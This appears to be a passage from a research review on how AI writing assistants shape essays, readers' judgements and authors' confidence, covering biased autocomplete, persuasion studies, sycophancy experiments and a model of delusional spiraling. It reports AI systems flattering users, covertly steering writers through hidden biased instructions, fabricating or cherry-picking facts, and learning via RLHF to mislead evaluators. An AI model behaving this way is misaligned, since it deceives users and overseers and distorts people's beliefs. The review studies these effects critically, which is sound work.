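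To compare the revisions, Abdulhai and colleagues converted each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them much further and mostly in the same direction. They describe the models' revisions as converging on support for self-driving cars. But embeddings also respond to style, and they give examples of the change in position without counting how many essays changed sides.

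In one example, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. When asked to revise the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the premise, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, even though the new premise counts against it.

The other example bears more directly on one-sidedness. A student who favoured self-driving cars had set out four objections: that they would not eliminate accidents, that people would need time to learn the technology, that other industries would lose money, and that the cars could not handle some decisions. GPT-5 mini kept the student's conclusion but reduced all four objections to a clause conceding that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. If models do lean towards the technology, the same lean weakens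 an opponent's essay and makes a supporter's more one-sided.

Ordinary proofreading is probably less risky than these examples suggest. The "minimal" instruction in Abdulhai and colleagues' study told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which is more than a minimal edit. Their grammar instruction was narrower, but in the main comparison the model also received the expert's comments on claims and evidence. When Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini corrected grammar without those comments, they moved the essays only about a third as far, so an author who wants only proofreading should probably leave such comments out of the prompt.

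### Assistants with a view of their own

Any bias in the assistants used in these experiments was accidental, but other researchers have built biased assistants on purpose to see whether they sway writers. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

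*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) extended this to more subjects in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Both people's writing and the attitudes they reported afterwards moved towards the assistant's position. A later version, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The subjects included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did.

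The researchers fixed these assistants' position without regard to the writer's, so the assistants were not sycophantic. A writer who disagreed with the assistant and moved towards its position was moving away from a preferred conclusion, the reverse of entrenchment. A writer who already agreed got one-sided help, much as an author does from an assistant that follows her lead. The average shift combines both groups of writers.

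*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how the suggestions work. The researchers interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written about social media with an opinionated assistant, replaying each session on screen during the interview. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

People usually begin an essay by searching their memory for something to say. In these sessions, a suggestion appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writer had finished a thought. Writers stopped composing to read it and considered whether they agreed with it instead of working out what they thought. Many accepted anything that didn't contradict what they had planned to say, then reworded it or added an example from their own lives. Bhat and colleagues call this *reactive writing*. One participant had intended to write mostly about the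 benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Participants still felt in control, since they could delete whatever they liked, although they had no say over which ideas appeared.

The larger set of sessions fits this account. People with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, partly because reading suggestions took time. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of that topic appearing in the essay by 3.97, so a topic that would otherwise appear in 30 per cent of essays would appear in about 63 per cent. The odds of the topic appearing in the words people typed themselves also rose, by a factor of 1.65.

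Those odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it completes what the writer has begun. A person who starts a sentence about loneliness will see suggestions about loneliness. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying.

Some writers resisted the suggestions. One who disliked social media found that favourable suggestions made them "want to argue against" the point, and another pushed back on a claim they disagreed with. This could even improve an essay, because a writer who answers an unwelcome suggestion includes an opposing claim and responds to it. The voting essay's author would have no such reaction to an assistant that favours compulsory voting. She would agree with nearly every suggestion, and these writers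 judged suggestions mainly by whether they agreed with them.

### A bias that students didn't notice

Suggestions can also change how a writer describes someone, even if she isn't trying to argue a point. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, asked 123 undergraduates to read a short biography of another student and write a career plan for them. Each biography came in two versions that differed only in the name and pronouns. Some participants wrote alone. The others had to consult Llama 3.3 70B at least three times. The model had hidden instructions either to judge by experience and skills alone or to steer men and women towards stereotypical careers. All participants wrote the final text themselves.

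Hossain and colleagues used a classifier to measure the share of sentences in each essay that described ambition, independence or achievement rather than warmth and cooperation. Without AI, the share was 12 percentage points higher in essays about men than in essays about women. The gap was 3 points with the neutral assistant and 24 with the biased one. Nearly all the change came from the essays about women, where the share fell from 63 per cent without AI to 48 per cent with the biased assistant. Without AI, 45.0 per cent of essays recommended a job typical of the person's gender, compared with 39.0 per cent with the neutral assistant and 71.4 per cent with the biased one. None of the 42 students who used the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual.

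The neutral assistant's apparent benefit is less certain, because students using it made stereotypical recommendations at a rate not significantly different from that of students working alone. About 60 per cent of the essays written with it recommended a male-dominated occupation, whether the person was a man or a woman. By this measure, an assistant that treats men and women alike can still narrow the range of ideas a writer considers.

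Telling people that an assistant has values may make them rely on it less. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 149 people in which showing writers an overview of the AI's supposed values reduced the share of text they took from it by about 20 per cent. This result concerns how much text people borrow, so it doesn't contradict the autocomplete experiments, where warnings failed to stop people's opinions from shifting.

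### Who has the idea first

The timing of the assistant's help may explain much of the disagreement between these results. When the assistant supplied ideas before the writer had settled on any, as it did for the reactive writers and probably for the students writing career plans, the text took on the assistant's slant. The assistant could add to an argument without replacing it if the writer had finished the argument first, as Zhi and colleagues' late users had. The light users in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern because their essays resembled unaided ones in content and in how much the writers felt the essays were their own.

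A writer with a thesis is therefore well placed to reject suggestions she disagrees with, and less likely to drift towards the assistant's view. But she is also the person most likely to welcome one-sided suggestions that support her thesis. Habits can also survive contrary suggestions. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Baumler and Daumé in which stereotypes persisted in people's stories even when the software suggested words that went against them. An assistant that occasionally mentions the right to abstain may have just as little effect on an author used to arguing for compulsory voting.

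Whether the assistant knows the author's view should also matter. The late user who asked whether the city should accept or reject the offer got both sides, while the person who asked how money leads to happiness got mostly one. Batista and Griffiths' participants, who had to state their hypothesis, also got little help from an ordinary assistant. But some of the models that edited the students' essays weakened the argument, even though they had been given all of it. Knowing the author's view seems to affect the assistant more when she asks for reasons than when she asks for a rewrite. This is a guess from comparing different experiments, because none of these essay studies randomly varied whether the assistant knew the writer's position.

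None of these studies tested committed experts either. The participants were crowdworkers and students, many of whom spent only minutes on a question they had no stake in. The typical writer with an autocomplete assistant finished in about three and a half minutes. A political philosopher who has published on compulsory voting already knows the standard objections, so a list of pros and cons would teach her little. She is also better at defending her thesis and has more to lose by giving it up.

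Zhi and colleagues' unaided writers gave so little space to the other side that almost any reminder could help them. But experienced writers usually include opposing material without help, as Wolfe and Britt found in their count of published pieces. An assistant therefore has little room to add a missing side to their essays, and more room to do what GPT-5 mini did to the student's four objections. Counting arguments wouldn't fully reveal the damage, because an objection would earn one point whether the essay answered it over two pages or conceded it in a clause.

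## Whether AI assistance makes weak arguments more convincing to readers

Readers of the finished essay on compulsory voting see only the text, not the conversation that produced it, and they can easily confuse three properties of its arguments. *Support* is how likely the conclusion is if the premises are true. *Expression* is how well the author has written the argument. *Persuasiveness* is how many readers the argument moves towards the conclusion, and how far. An assistant can improve expression and persuasiveness without changing support.

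Suppose the author's draft includes this passage:

> Australia makes people vote and it is a well-run country. So if we made people vote we would be better run too. It works there and I can't see why it wouldn't work here.

She asks an assistant to improve it and gets this:

> Australia requires its citizens to vote, and it is among the best-governed democracies in the world. If we adopted the same law, our government would be as good as Australia's.

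The new version reads better and would probably persuade more people, but the argument is no stronger. Both versions infer a cause from two facts about one country, without comparing Australia with well-run countries where voting is voluntary, or with Australia before it had the law. The revision also makes this fault harder to notice. When the author writes "I can't see why it wouldn't work here", they admit that they have no further reason, and a reader might respond by thinking of why it wouldn't. The revised wording, "That record speaks for itself", discourages readers from looking for objections.

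An assistant could also have given the argument better support by supplying the missing comparison. To show that AI makes weak arguments more convincing, an experiment therefore has to keep the premises fixed, change only the prose, and measure what readers believe afterwards. Most available studies do only part of this.

### How readers see AI-assisted writers

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared paragraphs that the same people produced with and without AI. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults rated their agreement with each of three political propositions, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the finished text, which participants could edit until it reflected their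 opinion. They changed the AI's paragraph in only 23 per cent of cases and preferred it to their own in 63 per cent.

Separate readers, who did not know AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 dimensions. In total, 11,091 readers took part, including those in a later study of remedies. Röttger and colleagues excluded AI paragraphs from the main comparison when the writers preferred their own, but all 29 ratings still shifted significantly.

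| What readers rated | Change with AI assistance (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| How informative the paragraph was | +23.4 |
| How optimistic the writer seemed | +9.6 |
| How clear the paragraph was | +9.5 |
| How confident the writer seemed | +7.8 |
| How extreme the writer's opinion seemed | +4.5 |
| How open the writer seemed to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| How angry the writer seemed | −3.7 |

Readers thought AI-assisted writers were better educated and richer than unassisted writers, and the odds that they took a writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high when AI had helped. Readers' impressions also matched the writers' descriptions of themselves less well with AI assistance, so the AI's help was not just making clear what the writers had failed to express.

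Apparent confidence rose most for writers whose own paragraphs had seemed least confident. The gain was 18.3 points for writers at the 10th percentile of initial apparent confidence, compared with 2.6 points at the 90th. If the voting essay's author has doubts about the fine, her readers may not be able to tell.

In one of two follow-up experiments, Röttger and colleagues asked 7,996 new readers to rate their agreement with political propositions before and after reading a paragraph about each. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. The researchers had chosen 200 pairs of paragraphs in which AI had changed readers' impressions the most and 200 in which it had changed them the least. The AI versions were 2.87 points more persuasive in the first group and no more persuasive in the second.

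In the trust experiment, 802 readers decided how much of 20 pence to give a paragraph's author. The author would supposedly receive three times that sum and could return some of it. Readers gave AI-assisted authors 1.56 pence more on average. The difference was 2.49 pence where distortion was high and 0.58 pence where it was low.

Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that distortion, rather than AI assistance in general, drives the effects. They can't establish this from their design, because they selected the high-distortion pairs rather than assigning distortion at random. AI changed impressions most where the original writing was weakest, so some of its advantage in those pairs may come from poor human paragraphs. The models in both follow-ups had also worked from bullet points and could add their own facts or reasons. Nobody graded the arguments, so some of the extra persuasion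 may have come from better support.

An author who asks only for polish can expect smaller changes. Ratings on the 20 numerical scales shifted by an average of 4.8 to 6.0 points when the models received a full paragraph to rewrite or improve, compared with more than 10 points when the models received only bullet points or a rating. The persuasion experiment did not include the rewritten or improved paragraphs.

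The unwanted changes were hard to separate from the welcome ones. Warning writers that AI tends to make opinions look more extreme did not make them edit more, and telling the model to preserve the writer's position had no significant effect. Röttger and colleagues then had the model write several candidate paragraphs and used a second model, trained on readers' ratings, to pick the one closest to the writer's apparent position. This cut the exaggeration by more than half. But the chosen paragraphs seemed less clear and confident, and writers preferred the AI version in 48.8 per cent of cases, down from 58.9 per cent.

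### Facts, persuasion and truth

Readers' ratings changed most for how informative the paragraphs seemed, and a much larger study suggests that this quality is what persuades people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.34 percentage points, compared with 10.60 for models told to use facts and evidence. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the simple instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point.

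Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Of the claims, 81 per cent were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62 per cent of its claims right, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded readers. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, and the number of false claims had no detectable effect once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims. Readers apparently respond to the amount of information, and a model that has to produce more of it makes more mistakes. A claim can also be accurate without supporting the conclusion. An essay could list a dozen true facts about Australian elections without giving any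 reason to think that compulsory voting improves government, and this study would have counted all twelve.

An essay will also persuade less than these conversations did. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the difference was 52 per cent for GPT-4.5.

*Just the Facts* (2026) reports more encouraging results from conversations in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. The AI was much less effective when it had to avoid evidence and reasoned counterargument. When it had to be brief, it used about half as many words and a third fewer claims, with no credible loss of effect. People seem to need some evidence, but more claims don't always persuade them further. In this case, the evidence also supported the true position.

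Correct arguments are not always more persuasive than incorrect ones. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they came to rely on an always-correct assistant in 67 per cent of cases and an always-wrong one in 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them in 48 per cent of cases, and the always-correct one did no better.

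Arguing for the truth helped only when participants had been very confident in their first answer. People who enjoy thinking hard, as measured by a questionnaire, resisted persuasion best. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. Jones and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, so participants had little knowledge to help them resist. People in a preliminary trial answered only 47 per cent of the questions correctly.

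### Training for approval

An earlier experiment seemed to show that training assistants itself makes their wrong arguments more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a small model that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. They accepted 41.0 per cent of the wrong answers before the training and 65.1 per cent after it, although the model was hardly more accurate. With a different reward model, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent.

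The trained model's arguments were better in ways unrelated to correctness. It invented plausible statistics and quoted fragments of the passage that suited its answer. It was also more consistent than the earlier version, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, and its errors about cause and effect were harder to spot.

Later work casts doubt on how far this finding applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the original code cut the passages so short during training that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passages, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. When they restored the full text and used a newer model that could read it, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.

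Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three original set-ups and did not repeat the test with human evaluators. They still accept that training a model on approval can reward it for misleading people. Their correction worked by giving the reward model a passage that contained the answer, so it is less reassuring about moral arguments than about reading comprehension. A rater comparing two defences of compulsory voting has no such passage and may have little to reward besides plausibility.

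### Referees and other expert readers

Most readers in these studies were members of the public or students. Referees know the subject and look for faults, so it would be a mistake to apply these percentages directly to scholarly readers.

The closest test of experts, *Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023), used professional editors rather than AI. The editors improved 30 papers by economics PhD students, and the students checked that the edits kept the papers' meaning. Thirty economists then each judged five original and five edited papers, without seeing both versions of any paper. They rated the edited papers 0.2 standard deviations higher for overall quality and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference. Only six of the economists guessed that the study was about writing.

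So the way a paper is written can influence experts' judgement of its academic quality, even when the research is the same. But the economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, which is more like an editor's first look than a referee's review. Some of the improvement may also have been deserved, since readers need to follow an argument before they can credit it.

AI-written prose doesn't seem to have the same effect on experts. In one experiment (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025, *Accepted with Minor Revisions*), researchers edited abstracts written by either people or a model, and other experts accepted or rejected the edited versions. The origin of an abstract made no difference to their decisions. Careful editing made acceptance more likely, especially when the researchers editing an abstract knew that a model had written it.

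Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found signs that referees may notice weak work despite polished prose. Among preprints with no trace of AI assistance, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted preprints, those with more complex prose were less likely to. Referees' scores for papers submitted to a 2024 machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. This is a correlation, based on an imperfect detector and on papers from before mid-2024, so it doesn't show that the referees recognised weak reasoning, and they may just have disliked the style. In *You Cannot Sound Like GPT* (2025), reviewers said they now treat a ChatGPT style as a clue to an author's background, and that they associate such backgrounds with the quality of the work.

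Some referees now use AI themselves. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), the machine-learning conference ICML randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to a conservative or a permissive policy on AI use. A paper's style may influence a model's assessment more than it influences the referee's own. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers in a more confident and a less confident style while preserving their content. One passage said that a task "poses a clear methodological challenge" in the more confident version and "appears challenging" in the less confident one. Six models reviewed the papers, and the more confident versions consistently received better reviews.

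The originals contained 1.5 hedging expressions per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. The comparison was therefore mostly between ordinary prose and very cautious prose, and the models may have been penalising hedging more than rewarding confidence. An author who follows their advice could delete qualifications that her argument needs. Deleting "may" from "compulsory voting may reduce inequality", for example, produces a different claim that needs more evidence.

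None of these studies gave referees the same flawed philosophical argument before and after an assistant had polished it. Such a test should record both how many referees found the flaw and how highly they rated the paper, because a referee might admire the prose and still reject the inference.

### Good arguments in clumsy prose

Better writing also helps good arguments, and an author with a sound case for compulsory voting has good reason to want it. But readers used to be able to infer something about an author's thinking from the quality of the prose.

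Suppose half of all arguments on a subject are strong, and that without assistance 80 per cent of the strong ones and 40 per cent of the weak ones are well written. A reader can then reasonably put the chance that an argument is strong at 67 per cent if the prose is good and 25 per cent if it is clumsy. If every author uses an assistant and everything is well written, readers can no longer use the prose to tell strong arguments from weak ones, and should put the chance at 50 per cent. A reader who still judges by the prose will put it at 67 per cent, even when the argument is weak.

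In this example, polishing helps the 20 per cent of strong arguments that readers would have underrated, but it also helps 60 per cent of the weak ones, so weak arguments gain more from readers who don't adjust. Real figures would differ, but the pattern fits two of the findings above. AI assistance changed readers' impressions most when the original writing was weak, and Feld and colleagues found that editing helped the worst-written papers most.

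Many underrated strong arguments probably come from people writing in a second language. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Language Barrier to AI Bias* (2025) reports that about 98 per cent of scientific publications are in English. It cites a study in which readers rated abstracts in "native-like" English as scientifically better than abstracts with the same content in "non-native-like" English. Removing that penalty makes readers' judgements more accurate.

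*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) concludes that AI partly evens out differences in scientific writing, with the strongest convergence among teams from countries whose languages are far from English. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions produced 43 to 89 per cent more papers after they adopted AI, depending on the archive. The increase was 24 to 46 per cent for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. These figures count papers, so they show that writing became easier but don't show that the arguments improved.

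The same scholars could lose some of this advantage if good prose no longer sets a submission apart. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers may then rely more on an author's reputation and institution, which would favour well-known researchers at prestigious institutions.

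## How agreement from an AI changes the author's confidence

Unlike the voting essay's other readers, its author has seen the assistant's praise for it. Several experiments have measured what people believe after talking with a model that agrees with them. Most concern personal quarrels or political opinions, and their results differ on whether an ordinary assistant hardens people's views or only one that researchers have told to agree does.

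### Convinced of being in the right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 models with people. They collected 3,027 requests for personal advice that already had a human answer, either a popular Reddit comment or a professional columnist's reply. A language model labelled every answer by whether it endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The *action endorsement rate* is the share of endorsements among answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action.

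The paper's headline finding is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The figures in its earlier version, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, show that this is a difference in percentage points. People endorsed 39.1 per cent of the actions, and the models endorsed between 77 and 94 per cent, or about 87 per cent on average. The gap is 48 points, and the ratio is more than two to one. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* treats the 49 per cent as a ratio and says that a chatbot is 49 per cent more likely than a person to affirm the user's view. At that ratio, the models would have endorsed only 58 per cent of the actions.

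The 49 seems to be an average of this gap and the results on two other sets of texts. One set was 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with 51 per cent of these writers, and the human rate was zero only because Cheng and colleagues had selected posts with that verdict. The other set was statements about potentially harmful actions, of which the models endorsed 47 per cent, with no human rate for comparison. The measure also leaves out most answers to the advice requests, since more than half of each model's replies and 68.5 per cent of the human ones took no explicit side. When Cheng and colleagues counted all the replies, two small models no longer endorsed more than people did, but the other nine still did.

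They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. The table shows the difference, on seven-point scales, between people who got an agreeing reply and people who got a critical one.

| What participants did | People | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined the same quarrels and read a reply labelled as coming from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
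| Discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the warmth of the reply nor whether it was labelled as human or AI changed these effects significantly. Participants trusted the supposed human adviser more, but the AI's agreement swayed them just as much. They also trusted the agreeing model 6 to 9 per cent more than the critical one and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. In the live conversations, similar shares of participants spontaneously described the agreeing chatbot (7 per cent) and the critical one (8 per cent) as objective or unbiased.

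The one-point gap in the live experiment could come from the agreeing chatbot making people surer, from the critical one making them doubt themselves, or from both. Cheng and colleagues told one chatbot to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to regard them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They had no neutral group to separate the two effects, partly because people often took neutral replies as mild approval.

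No one could say who was right in the real quarrels, because the researchers had deliberately looked for ambiguous ones. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of unwarranted confidence, because Reddit users had independently judged the person in the story to be in the wrong. Participants who read the agreeing reply ended up further from that verdict.

### Political opinions and self-image

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) includes the missing comparison and reports three experiments with 3,285 participants. In the first, as described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot was instructed to validate one group's view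 and to question another's. A third group used GPT-4o without special instructions, and a control group talked with it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and changed the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than the control conversation did. The chatbot without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although Rathje and colleagues had expected it to.

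People who talked with the validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. An author who rates her intelligence more highly after such a conversation may see less reason to doubt her arguments, although the experiments did not test this.

Participants considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the questioning one highly biased, though both had instructions to take a side. An author who makes the same mistake will discount the questioning chatbot's objections and treat the validating one's agreement as a second opinion.

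The third experiment separated the effect of validation from the effect of facts. Some of the validating and questioning chatbots gave facts about the issue, while others only expressed agreement or disagreement. Validating and questioning chatbots differed in their effect on how extreme participants' views were only when they supplied facts. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable but did little to change opinions. An essayist who tells her assistant to skip the compliments may therefore still receive the more influential part of its reply, a one-sided selection of facts.

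### An ordinary assistant compared with none

The largest test of ordinary assistants found that they pulled people away from their first inclination. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave each of 1,510 people ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how far to support a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided immediately, talked for about three minutes with a chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT, or talked with one given extra instructions to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

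The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it reduced the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. For the more agreeable chatbot, the figure was 77 per cent, and the gap was about the same as without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3 per cent had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further apart.

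The preferred explanation is that people tend to overlook considerations on the other side. Suppose someone who has just begun to favour compulsory voting hears three points for it and one against. If she had already thought of the three, she has learned only the objection, and her confidence should fall. In the earlier example, by contrast, the author treated all four considerations as new evidence.

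The ordinary chatbot also made people more certain that they had made the best choice, by 0.14 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer and 0.12 on the others. Some of this increase was justified, because errors on the questions with a correct answer fell by 0.12 standard deviations. The more agreeable chatbot raised certainty further but reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not significant in every analysis. These results come close to measuring entrenchment, but participants rated their certainty about their final choice, which had often moved away from their first leaning. The ordinary chatbot did not make them significantly more confident that their first leaning had been right.

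In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, people with an ordinary assistant became more confident, though nearly all failed to find the rule. They could discover that the rule was wider than their guess only if the assistant showed them an example that didn't fit it. By contrast, an assistant discussing a familiar decision can mention a consideration the user has neglected, even while it favours the user's side.

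Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more agreeable chatbot less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues, who compared ratings from people whose actions the AI defended with those from people whose actions it condemned. People may want some agreement, but only up to a point.

### How a perfect reasoner can spiral

We can learn little from a three-minute conversation about what happens over weeks. The Human Line Project, which collects such cases, has documented almost 300 people who became convinced of outlandish beliefs after long exchanges with chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy could cause this in someone who reasons perfectly.

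In the model, a question has two possible answers, and the user begins at 50 per cent on each. Any single fact has a probability of 3/5 of favouring the true answer and 2/5 of favouring the false one. The user knows these probabilities and applies Bayes' rule without error. Her only mistake is to assume that the chatbot picks facts at random and reports them truthfully. Each round has four steps:

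1. The user states an opinion, drawn from her current beliefs. If she is 70 per cent confident in an answer, she has a 70 per cent chance of stating it.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts that bear on the question.
3. With probability π, the chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and invents it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
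4. The user updates her beliefs, and the next round begins from there.

Each report multiplies the odds of the answer it favours by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5). One report raises the user's confidence in that answer from 50 to 60 per cent, and a second for the same answer raises it to 69. If reports for the false answer outnumber those against it by twelve, that is enough to make her 99 per cent confident in it. As she grows more confident, she states her opinion more often and so receives more support for it. Unlike the user in Batista and Griffiths' model, who names a hypothesis once, she can start with no preference, form an opinion by accident early on, and become convinced of it.

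Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate of sycophantic replies (π) and counted how often the user reached 99 per cent confidence in the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it happened in half the conversations when every reply was. The sycophantic chatbot supports whatever the user has just said, without aiming to convince her of anything.

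Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts made these spirals rarer but did not eliminate them, because it could still choose which true facts to present. When the user states the false answer, a randomly chosen fact supports it 40 per cent of the time. A chatbot choosing between two such facts will find at least one that supports the false answer 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6² = 0.64), and one choosing among ten will do so 99 per cent of the time. A subject like compulsory voting has far more than ten relevant facts, so an honest assistant could nearly always find one that supports the author's view.

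Knowing about the sycophancy also helps, but only partly. Chandra and colleagues told another simulated user everything about the chatbot's method except the value of π, which she had to infer from its replies while working on the question. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that range, the flattery was so obvious that she stopped relying on the replies. This protected her from the false answer, but she learned very little and her confidence stayed close to 50 per cent.

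Once π reached 0.2, the informed user still spiralled significantly more often with a chatbot that could not lie than with an impartial one. This chatbot misled her more often than the one that invented facts, probably because selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery. A label warning that an assistant may be sycophantic is therefore worth having, but the author can't rely on it to correct her confidence.

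The simulations show that a spiral can happen without bad reasoning, but not how common spirals are. Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate that π is between 50 and 70 per cent in leading models, but it comes from tests on mathematics and medical questions, where researchers pushed back against the models' answers. The simulated user also has no other source of information, while an author can read a book or ask a colleague. An author's assistant will eventually start repeating itself, whereas in the simulations every report is based on new and independent facts. Unlike a perfect reasoner, a real author may well give a repeated argument extra weight, particularly if the assistant phrases it differently each time.

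### Writing oneself into a view

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with imagined quarrels, participants wrote a message to the other person before they rated how right they had been. Some of the effect may have come from writing that message, because people who compose an argument for a view tend to move towards it (*self-persuasion*).

The classic demonstration is *The Influence of Role Playing on Opinion Change* (1954), by Irving Janis and Bert King. Students took turns giving an informal talk in favour of an assigned view, using a prepared outline, while other students listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further towards the view than the listeners did. In a 1956 follow-up, King and Janis gave students a complete script. Those who read it and then improvised a talk changed their opinions more than those who read it aloud.

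This suggests two opposite predictions about AI drafting. If persuasion comes from the effort of composing, an author who accepts four finished pages is like the student reading the script aloud, and her confidence should rise less than if she had written them herself. If it comes from the reasons, she should become more confident, because the assistant can supply more and better reasons than she would have found alone. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment favours the second prediction, since facts changed opinions and agreement alone did not. However, the participants were having conversations, not writing essays.

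The autocomplete research by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues comes closest to testing the two predictions. It found that writing with biased suggestions changed opinions more than reading ready-made arguments did, so taking part in the writing seems to matter even when software supplies some of the words. But because the comparison was with reading, it doesn't show whether people persuade themselves less with an assistant than when they write the same case alone. The participants also typed most of their text themselves. An author who requests a whole essay composes much less, and may hardly edit the result, as Röttger and colleagues found with shorter texts.

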